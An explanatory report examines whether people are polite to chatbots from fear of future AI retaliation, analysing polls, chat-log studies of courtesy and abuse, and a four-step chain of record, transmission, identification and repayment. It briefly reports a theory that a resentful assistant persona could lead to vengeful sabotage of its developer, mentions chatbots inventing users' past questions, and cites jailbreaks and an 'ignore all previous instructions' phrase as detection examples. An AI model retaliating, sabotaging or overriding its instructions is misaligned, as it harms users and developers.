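# Being polite to chatbots for fear of future AI retaliation: the belief and the evidence

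## The belief and the terms needed to test it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that converse in ordinary language. Many people write "please" and "thank you" to them. *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) reported that this was still a majority practice in Britain in November 2026. Some users say, usually with a smile, that they do it because AI may one day be in charge and will go easier on the people who were nice to it.

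The joke is about as old as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. Within weeks, according to Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, someone posted on X that anyone who left out the pleasantries had "clearly never seen a sci-fi movie". The best-known version came in April 2025 from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. An X user had wondered how much money the company was losing in electricity costs because people say "please" and "thank you" to its models. Altman replied, as quoted in TechRadar, "Tens of millions of dollars well spent–you never know."

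The figure is unreliable, since Altman gave no calculation and Quartz described his reply as cheeky. Some coverage missed the joke. In *Hot Take Argues Why You Should Say Please and Thank You*, Al-Sibai describes Altman as bemoaning the cost, although he had called the money well spent. The philosopher Evan Arnet (2025), in *Should You Thank Your AI?*, finds two separate worries in the last three words of the reply. One is that the AI may actually be conscious. The other is that AI overlords are coming and it is in our own interest to be nice. The worry examined here is the second, and people outside X hold it too. In one survey, 18 percent of polite US users gave it as their reason, according to TRT World's *Saying ‘Thank you’ to ChatGPT burns through millions*.

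### Precautionary politeness and other courtesy

Precautionary politeness is courtesy to a chatbot that comes at least partly from worry about how a future AI will treat people who were rude. The definition includes "at least partly" because people often have several reasons at once. Nathan Bos, who studies relations between humans and AI at Johns Hopkins University, gave Scientific American two reasons for politeness, neither of which involved an AI uprising. He said that "please" is good practice because it marks what follows as a request, and he attributed "thank you" to a well-mannered Michigan upbringing.

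The Michigan motive is habit. Linguists explain much of human politeness by "face", the self-image that people want others to respect; an order threatens it, and a "please" softens the threat. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots and concludes that they have no face to protect, so politeness isn't needed to get the request across. People are polite to them anyway; one developer on OpenAI's forum explained that "it's how I would talk to a real person who was helping me". Others defend the habit on principle. Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist at MIT, calls it a sign of respect toward oneself and worries that people who get used to barking orders at machines will start treating each other the same way. Arnet reaches a similar conclusion from Kant's argument that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people callous toward other people. None of these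 reasons depends on chatbot companies keeping records of conversations.

Bos's "please" is an example of courtesy meant to get better answers. Early work by a team in Tokyo found that polite prompts could produce better replies, though too much flattery could make them worse. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the wider research, accepts that models react to tone but finds no stable relationship between tone and how well they do a task. A user with this motive wants a better next reply and has no stake in what some other system does in ten years.

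Another reason for politeness is concern that the AI might have feelings. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) reports an experiment in which 28 participants named empathy as their reason for helping a chatbot, while people who declined to comfort it mostly said that it was just a program. Elgan (2026), in *How to dehumanize AI chatbots*, cites a 2024 Sentience Institute survey in which 17 percent of US adults believed that sentient AI already existed and another 38 percent weren't sure.

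Concern for a chatbot's feelings is for the AI's sake, whereas precaution is for one's own. The two are easy to confuse, and "you never know" can express either. But a person can be certain that chatbots feel nothing and still be nervous about what a later system will do, or can pity a chatbot without expecting reprisals.

One way to separate the motives is to ask what would make a person stop being polite. Someone who wants better answers would stop if shown proof that tone has no effect on them, and someone who worries about the chatbot's feelings would stop if shown proof that it has none. Probably nothing would stop the person with the Michigan upbringing. Precautionary politeness is the kind a person would drop on learning that no future AI will ever connect a rude message with its sender, or act on it.

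### What a language model is

Whether that could happen depends on how these systems work. A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To write a reply, the software picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that are set during training and don't change with ordinary use.

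Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, including books, news articles, computer code and arguments on web forums. *The persona selection model*, by Claude's maker Anthropic, likens the result to an "incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". Predicting text well can require more than the word "autocomplete" suggests. The full version of the same account, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model needs some way of multiplying to continue correctly. In another example, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue that story, a model needs some representation of what each of them is after. The training text also includes a good deal of fiction about machines that turn on people, with HAL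 9000 and the Terminator as the usual examples.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers lay out text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's lines. They then adjust the weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The resulting character is the model's persona. Marks and colleagues stress that the model is something like an author, while the persona is a character in what it writes. They theorize that post-training mostly selects and refines a human-like character that pretraining had already made available. They are confident that this is an important part of the explanation but unsure how complete it is. They also think it could fit future models less well as developers put more into post-training.

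The theory matters here because it suggests how something like a grudge could appear in a model that nobody designed to have one. Humans resent bad treatment, and the persona is built from training text full of humans. To judge the risk from a particular model, one would need to know its dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies to act in certain ways in certain kinds of situations. A tendency to decline to help with crimes is a disposition, and so would be a tendency to sabotage the work of people who swear at the model. A disposition need not involve feelings, so a model could have a vengeful one without experiencing anything, and the user it acted against would be no better off.

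A model's context window is the text it can read while producing a reply, including the conversation so far. An insult at the start of a chat is part of the context window and can affect every later reply in that chat, but it doesn't change the weights. A new chat's context window doesn't include the old conversation unless the service adds something from it. Many services do this through product memory, which is notes or past chats that the service saves outside the weights and later returns to the context window. A company may also use saved chats to train its next model, which has different consequences from product memory.

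### Three beliefs and four conditions

The fear of a vengeful AI combines three beliefs: that the chatbot remembers how the user treated it, that a future AI will know about this treatment, and that a future AI will care. Each can be true or false independently of the others.

Users disagree widely about what a chatbot remembers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory feature. A substantial group thought that memory ended with the dialogue. Others thought their chats went into the model's training data. Some, often those with technical experience, described the model as extracting key points and storing them separately, which is close to what product memory does. Several said they didn't know how it worked. Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common each view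 is, but they show that people can mean different things by "it remembers me".

Chatbots add to the confusion about whether they keep a record of past conversations. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who referred to earlier sessions as if the model had access to them; in one exchange, the model's reply seemed to accept the mistake instead of correcting it. The Daily Dot found that when TikTok users asked ChatGPT for the most ridiculous thing they had ever asked it, it made up questions, and people responded as though it knew them deeply. In *How overworked is your ChatGPT?*, Gusain (2026) reported a January 2026 craze for images in which ChatGPT showed how it "feels" about its user. A text predictor would produce a confident answer about the past with or without a record, so such answers are poor evidence that a record exists.

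Even if a chatbot remembers a user, a future AI may not know how that user treated the chatbot. The future AI would be a different system, with different weights and perhaps a different owner. A service might keep notes on a user for years and delete them before any successor could read them. Conversely, a chat that the product can no longer recall may still be in a company's training data. But using a chat to slightly adjust some of a model's weights is very different from storing a record of it under the user's name.

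The belief that a future AI will care how people treated it is a claim about the AI's disposition, and it has some backing from people who build these systems. Marks and colleagues write that if the Assistant persona includes the belief that humans have mistreated it, the model might portray the persona as resentful, which could lead to AI assistants "vengefully sabotaging their developer". They infer this possibility from their theory and have not observed it. The resentment they describe is aimed at the developer or at humanity as a whole, not at individual users who were rude.

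None of the three beliefs mentions power, and the fear needs that as well. Put in full, it comes true only if four conditions hold:

1. **Recorded.** Something keeps a record of how the person treated the AI.
2. **Transmitted.** The record reaches a later AI system.
3. **Identified.** That system can tell who the person is.
4. **Repaid.** That system is both disposed and able to repay them.

Repayment here means retaliation, an AI system harming someone because of how that person treated it or other AIs. If a model merely stops working for an abusive user, this report counts that separately as withdrawal.

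A future AI could retaliate against someone for being rude to a chatbot only if every condition holds. A record of the rudeness must exist, the later system must have access to it, and the record must identify the person. The system must also be disposed to retaliate and have the means to do so.

Precautionary politeness makes sense only if a future AI treats people differently according to their conduct, which requires it to identify who was polite. An AI hostile to all of humanity wouldn't need to identify anyone, but it would harm polite and rude people alike, so being polite would offer no protection.

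The probability of the whole chain is the probability of a record, times the probability of transmission given a record, times the probability of identification given both, times the probability of repayment given all three. This product shrinks quickly as uncertain steps are added. The numbers below are invented, only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Condition | Invented probability, if the earlier conditions hold | Running total |
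|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 90% | 90% |
| Transmitted | 50% | 45% |
| Identified | 20% | 9% |
| Repaid | 5% | 0.45% |

Someone who started out thinking "they certainly keep the chats" ends up with a probability of about 1 in 220 that all four steps hold. Having four steps doesn't by itself make the outcome unlikely. If each step had a 90 percent chance, the total would still be 66 percent. For the total to be low, at least one step has to be unlikely, and the total can never be higher than the probability of the least likely step.

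The arithmetic is also easy to misuse. Each figure has to be the probability of a condition given that the earlier ones hold, which can be much higher than its probability today. For example, repayment might be much more likely in a world where someone has built an AI that looks up individuals by name in old chat logs than it is in ours. Multiplying four figures that each describe today's world would then give too low an answer. A low answer also doesn't settle whether to bother with "please", since that depends on how bad the punishment would be and how much effort the courtesy takes. This is a question about insurance, which is discussed later.

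The later sections test these conditions. How companies store conversations and train on them is relevant to recording, transmission and identification. Repayment is harder to test. The evidence on it comes from experiments on how models respond to abuse and how training text shapes their character, and from the few cases in which a person's treatment of an AI had consequences.

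## What users say in surveys about why they are polite

The figure most often quoted for precautionary politeness comes from a December 2024 survey of 510 people in the US and 518 in the UK by Future, the publisher of TechRadar. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reported that 51 percent of the Americans and 45 percent of the Britons used AI, including smart speakers as well as chatbots. Among those users, 67 percent in the US and 71 percent in the UK were polite to it. Most of the polite users said they did it because it was nice or the right thing to do. The rest, 18 percent in the US and 17 percent in the UK, said they were polite in case of an AI uprising. The 18 percent that TRT World reported is the US figure from this survey.

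Each percentage is a share of the group before it, so few people are left at the end. Multiplying through gives approximate head counts.

| | US | UK | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 510 | 518 | 1,028 |
| Use AI | 260 | 233 | 493 |
| Polite to it | 174 | 165 | 339 |
| Polite in case of an uprising | 31 | 28 | 59 |

Those 59 people make up 17 percent of the polite users, 12 percent of the AI users and 6 percent of everyone Future surveyed.

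The 12 percent figure is also imprecise. With 493 AI users, its 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 493), or about 2.9 percentage points, so the true share of AI users who would give this answer could be anywhere from 9 to 15 percent. Even that range assumes Future drew its respondents at random.

### How the 12 percent went astray

Several outlets reported the percentages as shares of the wrong group. TechRadar's own summary gives 12 percent as a share of "respondents", which would be about 123 people, twice the real number. GovTech's *How many people are polite to AI* gave it as a share of polite US users, alongside the 82 percent who were polite because it's nice. Those two groups should include every polite user, but the percentages add up to only 94. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM correctly reported 82 and 18 percent, but as shares of everyone surveyed, which would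 make the 18 percent 185 people. It also changed the reason from fear of an uprising to fear that AI may "become sentient and hold them accountable for their manners".

GovTech made the same mistake with the impolite users. It reported that 20 percent of them wanted to be brief and 13 percent thought of AI as just a machine, which leaves two-thirds of them without a reason. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* gives the same numbers as shares of all respondents. It reports that 12 percent were polite because they feared a robot uprising, 55 percent were polite for other reasons, 20 percent skipped politeness for efficiency and 13 percent didn't think AI was worthy of it, which adds up to 100. These numbers also match TechRadar's American results, since 55 and 12 make the 67 percent who were polite, and 12 is 18 percent of 67.

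Future apparently asked AI users a single question with four answers, two for polite people and two for impolite people. Neither article prints the questionnaire, so this is an inference, but it closely fits what they report. If it's right, polite users could choose only "it's nice" or "in case of an uprising". Someone who says "please" to get better answers, to set an example for a child, or out of pity for the machine would have had to pick one of those two. Most presumably picked niceness, though some may have picked the uprising as a joke.

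Tom's Guide also reported that the share of people giving the uprising answer had fallen from 18 percent in the previous poll. That would be a drop of a third in three months, but it is probably unreliable because the two outlets' figures for the earlier poll don't match. TechRadar's figures imply that 64 percent of US users and 60 percent of UK users were polite in that poll, whereas the two polite answers in Tom's Guide's version add up to 67 percent.

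### A belief that 39 percent hold

Talker Research, a polling company, found a much bigger number when it surveyed 2,000 Americans online between June 21 and 24, 2024. Thirty-nine percent thought that our past behavior toward "AI, Alexa, Siri and all things robot" will one day be "taken into account somehow". That wording is Talker's paraphrase, and its published results don't include the exact statement that people agreed with. The company offers the questionnaire on request.

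The paraphrase doesn't specify who will take our behavior into account, which could be a vengeful machine or a company deciding which customers to serve. It also doesn't specify that the consequences would be bad. Two months later, iHeart's *Should we be polite to our AI overlords?* (2024) reported that 39 percent thought our behavior "might come back to haunt us someday", which does imply bad consequences.

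Even a precise version of the statement would measure belief rather than motive. The 39 percent is a share of everyone in the poll, including people who are rude to AI. In the same poll, 44 percent described themselves as polite to it. The published figures are consistent with any overlap between these two groups, from 0 to 39 percent of respondents. Someone in both groups could still be polite for another reason, just as someone who believes in hell may give to charity because they like the charity.

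Talker asked the polite users for their reasons, and fear isn't among the answers it published. Sixty-eight percent said "it's just my way", and 29 percent felt that everyone deserves manners, human or not. If each person could give only one reason, about 3 percent gave some other answer. If they could give several, some may have mentioned fear without Talker reporting it. Either way, the poll doesn't support the claim that four in ten Americans are polite to chatbots out of fear.

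Far more than 12 percent of users also hold other beliefs that the fear draws on. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports a survey of 500 US users of language models that Elon University ran in January 2025, a month after Future's. Forty percent thought it likely that the models would develop their own identity and goals within a decade, and 53 percent thought they would surpass human intelligence in most important ways, though 55 percent thought it likely that humans would control them. The pollster selected people by chance instead of taking volunteers, so the survey is better evidence about users in general than the Talker poll, even with a margin of error of 5.1 points. Many people evidently expect powerful AI with its own aims but don't conclude that they should say "thank you" to it, or at least don't give that as their reason for being polite.

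### Reasons in people's own words

Letting people state their own reasons avoids the problem with Future's two options. Talker Research did this in a March 2026 poll of 2,000 US office workers for TripleTen, which sells technology courses. One worker, in an answer Talker introduced as "survival humor", wanted to be "remembered positively when our robot overlords take over". The answer assumes that a record exists, that a later system can read it and that it identifies the worker, though the worker was hoping for a reward and not just trying to escape punishment.

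Other workers gave different reasons. One thought that "please" makes a correct response more likely. Another worried about getting used to being rude, because "it might carry over". A third said, "AI learns from me — I want it to model my manners." This worker wanted to improve AI's future behavior, which differs from precaution because the reason would still apply if no system could ever identify who had sent the messages. Talker published a handful of answers without counting them, so they show the range of reasons but not how common each one is.

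### How many people say they are polite

Pollsters have asked about courtesy itself more often than about the reasons for it. Their results for Americans run from 32 to 86 percent.

| Poll | Who answered | What counted as polite | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talker Research, June 2024 | 2,000 Americans | Describing one's own style as polite | 44% |
| Future, December 2024 | AI users in the US and UK | Choosing a "polite" answer | US 67%, UK 71% |
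| YouGov, June and July 2025 | Over 12,000 AI users in 17 countries | "Please" or "thank you" always or often | 43% overall, US 32%, UK 45% |
| Ipsos, July 2025 | 1,807 British adults | Polite language always or sometimes | 67% |
| Talker Research for TripleTen, March 2026 | 2,000 US office workers | Using "please" and "thank you" with AI | 86% |

Much of the spread comes from what each pollster counted as polite. Both YouGov and Ipsos surveyed Britons in July 2025. YouGov's 45 percent included only people who are polite always or often, whereas the 67 percent in Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025) combined "always" with "sometimes". Ipsos rounded this up to "3 in 4", which is slightly too high even if the 8 percent who didn't know are excluded. The 70 percent of Britons that Moore reported in November 2026 is close to Ipsos' looser figure, so the gap between it and YouGov's 45 percent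 doesn't show that Britons became more polite.

The YouGov poll is the best for comparing countries because it measured the same thing everywhere. Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025) ranks the United Arab Emirates as the most polite country, at 55.5 percent, followed by Mexico and India. Denmark was last at 31.1 percent, just behind the US. YouGov's own account, which the Oregon station KTVZ ran as *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*, adds that 18 percent of users across all the countries are always polite and 17 percent never are. Neither account gives reasons. The difference between Mexico and Denmark could come from how people there speak to each other, what they use AI for, or how they answer surveys, and nothing in the figures connects it to fear of AI.

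American women were 14 points more likely than American men to be polite in the YouGov poll. In Talker's 2024 poll, 34 percent of men thought it was fine to be rude to or swear at AI, compared with 20 percent of women. The same poll found that 56 percent of Generation Z were polite, compared with 39 percent of baby boomers.

The 86 percent figure for office workers is an outlier partly because 60 percent of TripleTen's respondents held management or other leadership positions, and the YouGov research found that Americans with management responsibilities were the most courteous group. Only 27 percent of TripleTen's respondents said "please" and "thank you" every time.

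TripleTen also had a commercial interest in the subject. Its release quotes the company's own AI expert arguing that courtesy improves what the AI produces, a claim tested in the experiments described later. Other sponsors have had similar interests. Moonpig, a greeting-card company that benefits when people want to thank each other, announced a "Digital Manners" trend in the UK. According to IT Brief UK, 27 percent of Moonpig's respondents said they thank their satnav when they reach their destination. A sponsor's interest doesn't make the numbers false, but it affects which questions the pollster asks and which answers appear in the press release, where a joke about AI overlords is more likely to be included than an answer like "it's just my way".

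Polls about rudeness vary even more. In Talker's 2024 poll, 7 percent of Americans described their own style as sometimes impolite. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reported that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. In a survey by Tidio, which sells customer-service chatbots, nearly 70 percent reported swearing at one, according to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*. Asking people about their usual style will produce a lower number than asking whether they have ever sworn at a chatbot, because someone who says "thank you" on most days may still swear when the bot repeatedly misunderstands a refund request.

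All of these figures depend on people describing their own behavior accurately, and measured behavior looks much less polite. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified 5.6 percent of 250,000 conversations as polite and 81.5 percent as blunt.

### Beliefs about memory and sentience

Someone who fears retaliation from a future AI presumably expects to be remembered. Evidence of what people believe about AI memory comes mostly from interviews and chat logs, which show the kinds of belief people hold but not how common they are. In the interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), some users understood that their messages would go into the training data, and several of them thought they had their own personalized model. Other users thought their input served as a signal of how good the answers were.

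The idea of a personal model fits the fear well. A model trained on one person's chats wouldn't need to look up who that person was, so it would already meet the third of the four conditions, identification. People who think their chats disappear into training data shared with everyone have less reason to expect recognition. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought that memory ended with the conversation, so they had no reason to expect ChatGPT to recognize them or remember an insult in a new chat. When ChatGPT got stuck, they would start a new chat to "reset" it.

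People both overestimate and underestimate what chatbots remember. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists as errors both the belief that models "learn from my chats and remember me" and the belief that they "remember nothing". *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* describes a user who asked a model to help finish code "that you and i were working on earlier" and then pushed back when it didn't know the background. That user learned within a few messages that the model didn't remember, but someone who expects AI to remember them in 2040 gets no such correction. These studies deal with privacy, programming and public understanding, and don't show whether people who expect to be remembered are more polite.

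There is better data on beliefs about sentience, the capacity to have feelings or experiences. The newest figures come from the Sentience Institute, a US research group, which surveyed 1,099 US adults in November and December 2024. Seventeen percent believed that some AI was already sentient, the figure Elgan cited, and another 45 percent thought that none was yet. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reported that about one in five believed this in 2023, so the share had hardly changed. The institute ran another wave of the survey in 2025, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026).

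How a pollster finds its respondents can change these numbers substantially. In 2024 the institute put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that many academics use to recruit participants. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reported that only 11 percent of them thought sentient AI existed, and 64 percent thought it didn't. The Prolific group also saw less risk in AI and had more experience with it. In that group, 64 percent had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29 percent in the main sample. But neither experience nor demographics reliably explained the differences between the groups. The gap between pollsters can be wider still. For 2023, *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) compares the institute's 19 percent with 5 percent in a poll by the firm Public First.

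The same caution applies to the 12 percent figure. Future's margin of error of 2.9 points doesn't cover the choice of panel, which alone changed the result on sentience by 6 points. A panel that sees less risk in AI would probably also include fewer people who tick "in case of an uprising".

Believing that AI is sentient is poor evidence that someone is polite as a precaution, since the belief fits being polite for the AI's sake at least as well. In the Ipsos poll, 13 percent of British adults agreed that AI can feel emotion, while 56 percent agreed that its advance threatens the current structure of society, so worry about AI is not confined to people who think it has feelings.

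### Jokes and mixed motives

It's hard to know how many of Future's 59 people meant what they said. The joke was two years old by then, and Scientific American had already called it a "running gag". Tom's Guide interpreted the fear as "tongue-in-cheek" and the response as "clearly playful". TechRadar's senior AI writer, John-Anthony Disotto, suspected from the same results that many people are "subconsciously scared of what the future holds". The survey can't settle this, because someone who is amused and someone who is frightened would tick the same box. Many people are probably both amused and slightly worried, since people often joke about things that bother them a little.

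Joking answers make the 12 percent figure too high as an estimate of serious fear, but mixed motives make it too low as an estimate of precautionary politeness as defined here. If Future allowed only one answer each, a person who is polite mostly because of upbringing and slightly out of nervousness would have chosen "it's nice" and not been counted. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

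The 12 percent is therefore best read as the share of US and UK AI users who, in late 2024, chose the answer about an uprising when the only other reason offered was probably niceness. Fewer people are probably polite mainly because they sincerely fear reprisals, since fear rarely comes up when people can give other reasons. Slight worry may well be a more common reason, but no poll has measured how many people have it.

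A better survey wouldn't be difficult to run. The pollster would first ask polite users for their reasons without suggesting any, then let them tick all that apply from a full list. Anyone who ticked fear of an AI uprising would then be asked how likely they think it is that a future AI will punish people who were rude, and whether they would stop saying "please" if they learned that no AI could ever do so. Someone who ticked it as a joke would probably answer "not at all likely" to the first question. Only people who answered "yes" to the second would be saying "please" as a precaution.

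## What chat logs show about courtesy and abuse

Chat logs record what people typed, so researchers don't have to rely on people's accounts of their own manners. The findings still depend on who collected the conversations and how researchers decided which ones were polite.

For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, a team at Stanford studied 249,834 conversations that Anthropic drew at random from the Claude.ai website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. The sample included free and paid consumer accounts but not Claude Code or Claude Cowork, the products in which Claude works as an agent. A language model gave the user's tone in each conversation one of five labels.

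| Label | What it means | Share | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Bare requests, no softening words, no acknowledgment of replies | 81.5% | 203,600 |
| Neutral | Matter-of-fact, without the usual courtesy words | 11.6% | 29,000 |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedging or appreciation | 5.6% | 14,000 |
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending, hostile or demeaning | 0.9% | 2,200 |
| Deferential | Apologetic or polite to excess | 0.4% | 1,000 |

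This definition of "blunt" covers ordinary use, such as typing "capital of Mongolia", reading the answer and closing the window. The line between blunt and neutral is thin because both lack courtesy words. It is safer to combine them and say that about 93 percent of the conversations had no conventional courtesy, 6 percent had some and 1 percent were rude. The difference between leaving out courtesy and being rude matters to anyone worried about reprisals. The early joke on X was about people who leave out the pleasantries, which would cover nearly everyone. An AI that minded only hostility would object to few of these conversations.

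### How far to trust the labels

The Stanford team never saw the conversations. Anthropic analyzed them with Clio, its tool for summarizing chats without exposing individual ones, and gave the team totals for groups of conversations. The team therefore had to test its labels on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For each attribute, the team labeled ten random conversations by hand and compared the results with a small Claude model's labels. Agreement started at 56 percent, and the team reworded the instructions until it reached 100 percent on the sampled conversations.

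That is closer to fitting than to testing. Even a perfect score on ten fresh conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70 percent. If rudeness is as rare in WildChat as the labels suggest it is on Claude.ai, ten random conversations have a more than 90 percent chance of including no rude ones. In that case, the team never checked how the model handles rudeness.

The researchers also scored how evenly each attribute's labels were spread across conversations, from 0 (all under one label) to 1 (an even spread). The scores they report for other attributes are between 0.75 and 0.80. They report none for politeness, but the shares in the table give a score of about 0.40. Most people may write bluntly to Claude, but a classifier that overuses the label "blunt" would produce the same low score.

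The 0.9 percent figure for rudeness could also be too low because Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies before it shared the data. The removed conversations made up less than 5 percent of the total, but that could still be several times the number labeled rude, and some may have been hostile.

Still, users seem to be rude only rarely, even when a conversation goes wrong. In the logs, 49.7 percent of conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. Even if all the rudeness occurred in these conversations, fewer than one in fifty of them had a rude user.

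### Who insults a chatbot, and when

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, studied abuse in a much older set of 777,453 English conversations, dating from April to August 2023. The conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models, and a related demo. Many visitors came to probe the models or get explicit text out of them, so the rates of abuse don't carry over to ordinary use in 2026, though the ways it arises are more likely to.

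The study used two detectors. One was a list of word patterns for insults, threats, profanity and pressure on the model, including jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. The other was OpenAI's moderation filter, which labels toxic content and whose results came with the data. The detectors barely agreed, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, the filter flags a request for a racist joke, which is toxic but doesn't attack the model, but misses an order to ignore all previous instructions, which pressures the model without toxic language.

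Zeng and colleagues had a Claude model judge samples of the flagged messages to find out how many really mistreated the chatbot. The estimate below combines their counts with the share of sampled messages that Claude confirmed as mistreatment.

| Flagged by | User messages | Judged genuine | Estimated genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,260 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,130 |
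| Filter only (harassment or hate) | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,070 |
| Total | 44,999 | 30% | 13,470 |

The 13,470 messages are 0.90 percent of about 1.5 million user messages. After the correction, the biggest categories are jailbreaks, at 0.35 percent of messages, and pressure for sexual content, at 0.32 percent, so much of the total isn't abuse in the everyday sense. The correction reduces the estimate for profanity the most. The word list flagged profanity in 0.79 percent of messages, but the judge accepted only 11.5 percent of the profanity cases it reviewed, which lowers the estimate to about 0.09 percent.

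The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add mistreatment that both detectors missed. When the team read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, they found four that should have counted under a broader definition of mistreatment. The sample is tiny, but even the low end of the margin of error, 5.5 percent, is about six times the headline rate of 0.90 percent. That rate is best treated as the amount of mistreatment these detectors can find.

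Some models received far more hostility than others. The filter flagged harassment in 0.54 percent of conversations with Claude 1 and 7.21 percent of those with FastChat-T5, a small early model. Most of the variation reflects which users each model attracted, rather than abuse provoked by bad responses. The rates differed most in users' first messages, written before the model had produced anything, where they ranged from 0.20 to 7.03 percent. In later messages they ranged only from 0.34 to 2.26 percent. Removing duplicate opening prompts narrows the difference in first messages but doesn't eliminate it.

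This comparison relies on the filter alone, and by the estimates in the table, fewer than one in seven of the filter's harassment flags involved an attack on the model. Most of the 13-fold difference probably comes from where people went to ask for toxic text, with a smaller part from whom they insulted.

Users sent a hostile message after 3.16 percent of the replies in which the model apologized and after 1.66 percent of other replies. The link appeared in 20 of the 23 models with enough data, and it remained after adjusting for the reply's length, its place in the conversation and whether the model had refused a request. Part of the link comes from users who were already angry. Adjusting for hostility in the user's previous message reduces the increase in the odds of a hostile message after an apology from 56 to 25 percent.

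An apology may annoy people, especially as more than half of the real apologies came without a fix. It may also just be a sign that the conversation is going badly. The comparison between models supports the second explanation. Models that apologized more received less hostility after their replies, presumably because they were better and frustrated people less. Only an experiment that varied the apologies could show which explanation is right.

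The timing of the abuse is also consistent with frustration. Jailbreaks were most common in the first message, as one would expect of something people prepare in advance. But in conversations with at least twelve user messages, insults, threats and swearing rose from 0.53 percent of second messages to 1.25 percent of twelfth messages. Both figures come from the same conversations, so the rise isn't explained by hostile people having longer chats.

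### Insults and unsolved problems

The most recent figures on abuse, published by a company called Searchable, are the source of the claim Cawley reported that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. The claim is based on messages rather than a poll. CNews' *Каждый третй пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026) puts the number of messages at 8 million. In the Taiwanese report *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, 葉 (2026) writes that they were anonymous and that Americans sent them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026.

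Searchable benefits commercially from the attention. Its ranking of states by rudeness, with Nevada the worst, gives local media a reason to mention the company. For example, *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*, from the Washington state radio station NEWStalk 870, quotes Searchable's finding that 19.1 of every 10,000 words Americans sent to the chatbots were derogatory, or about one in 520.

How the company obtained messages from three competing services may also affect the findings. According to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, users exchanged the messages voluntarily. If that means they volunteered their chats for analysis, they may differ from other users and may have withheld chats they were ashamed of.

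The most widely spread finding, according to 葉, is that users' problems were resolved 24 percent of the time when they used insults and 35 percent when they didn't. Several outlets treated this as cause and effect. The headline of *Stop swearing at ChatGPT* (Caddy, 2026) suggests that rudeness "could be making its answers worse", and 24 Канал told readers that the research had proved a direct negative effect. Someone who already suspects chatbots of holding grudges could easily take such coverage as confirmation.

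The gap doesn't show that, because the chatbot's failure often comes before the insult. Of the hostile messages, 52 percent came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, misunderstood a request or given a wrong or invented answer, and another 8 percent came after it had refused or lectured the user. People often swear at a chatbot when it keeps failing, and the problems it keeps failing on are the least likely to be solved.

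As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot ignores tone and resolves 50 percent of easy problems and 20 percent of hard ones. It would resolve 35 percent of civil complaints if half of them were about easy problems. If people mostly used insults when they had hard problems, so that only one in eight insulting complaints was about an easy one, it would resolve 24 percent of those complaints. The difference in difficulty alone would account for all of Searchable's gap.

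Insults could also do some harm without any retaliation. "This is garbage" doesn't identify which part to fix, and an angry person may give up sooner. Criticism itself doesn't seem to prevent a productive outcome in the Claude conversations. Among conversations with friction in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, 81.5 percent ended productively when the user challenged the model's reasoning, and 76.8 percent when the user corrected a factual error. These are correlations too, and a user who can correct an error already knows a good deal about the subject, which may explain the outcome. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers have to send the same request in different tones, as in the experiments described later.

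### Why polite people have blunt conversations

Clear majorities in several polls describe themselves as polite to AI, but only 6 percent of the Claude conversations were polite or deferential. This is partly because polls count people, whereas the Stanford study counted conversations. If 70 out of 100 people are polite in one of every twelve conversations and the other 30 never are, 70 percent can truthfully say they are sometimes polite, even though just under 6 percent of all conversations are polite.

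Rudeness works the same way. If each conversation had a 0.9 percent chance of being rude, someone who had 45 conversations in a year would have a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.991⁴⁵) of being rude at least once. So Searchable's "one in three" and the Stanford study's "one in a hundred" could describe the same behavior. Real rudeness probably isn't spread so evenly, but neither source's published figures show how much of it comes from a few people.

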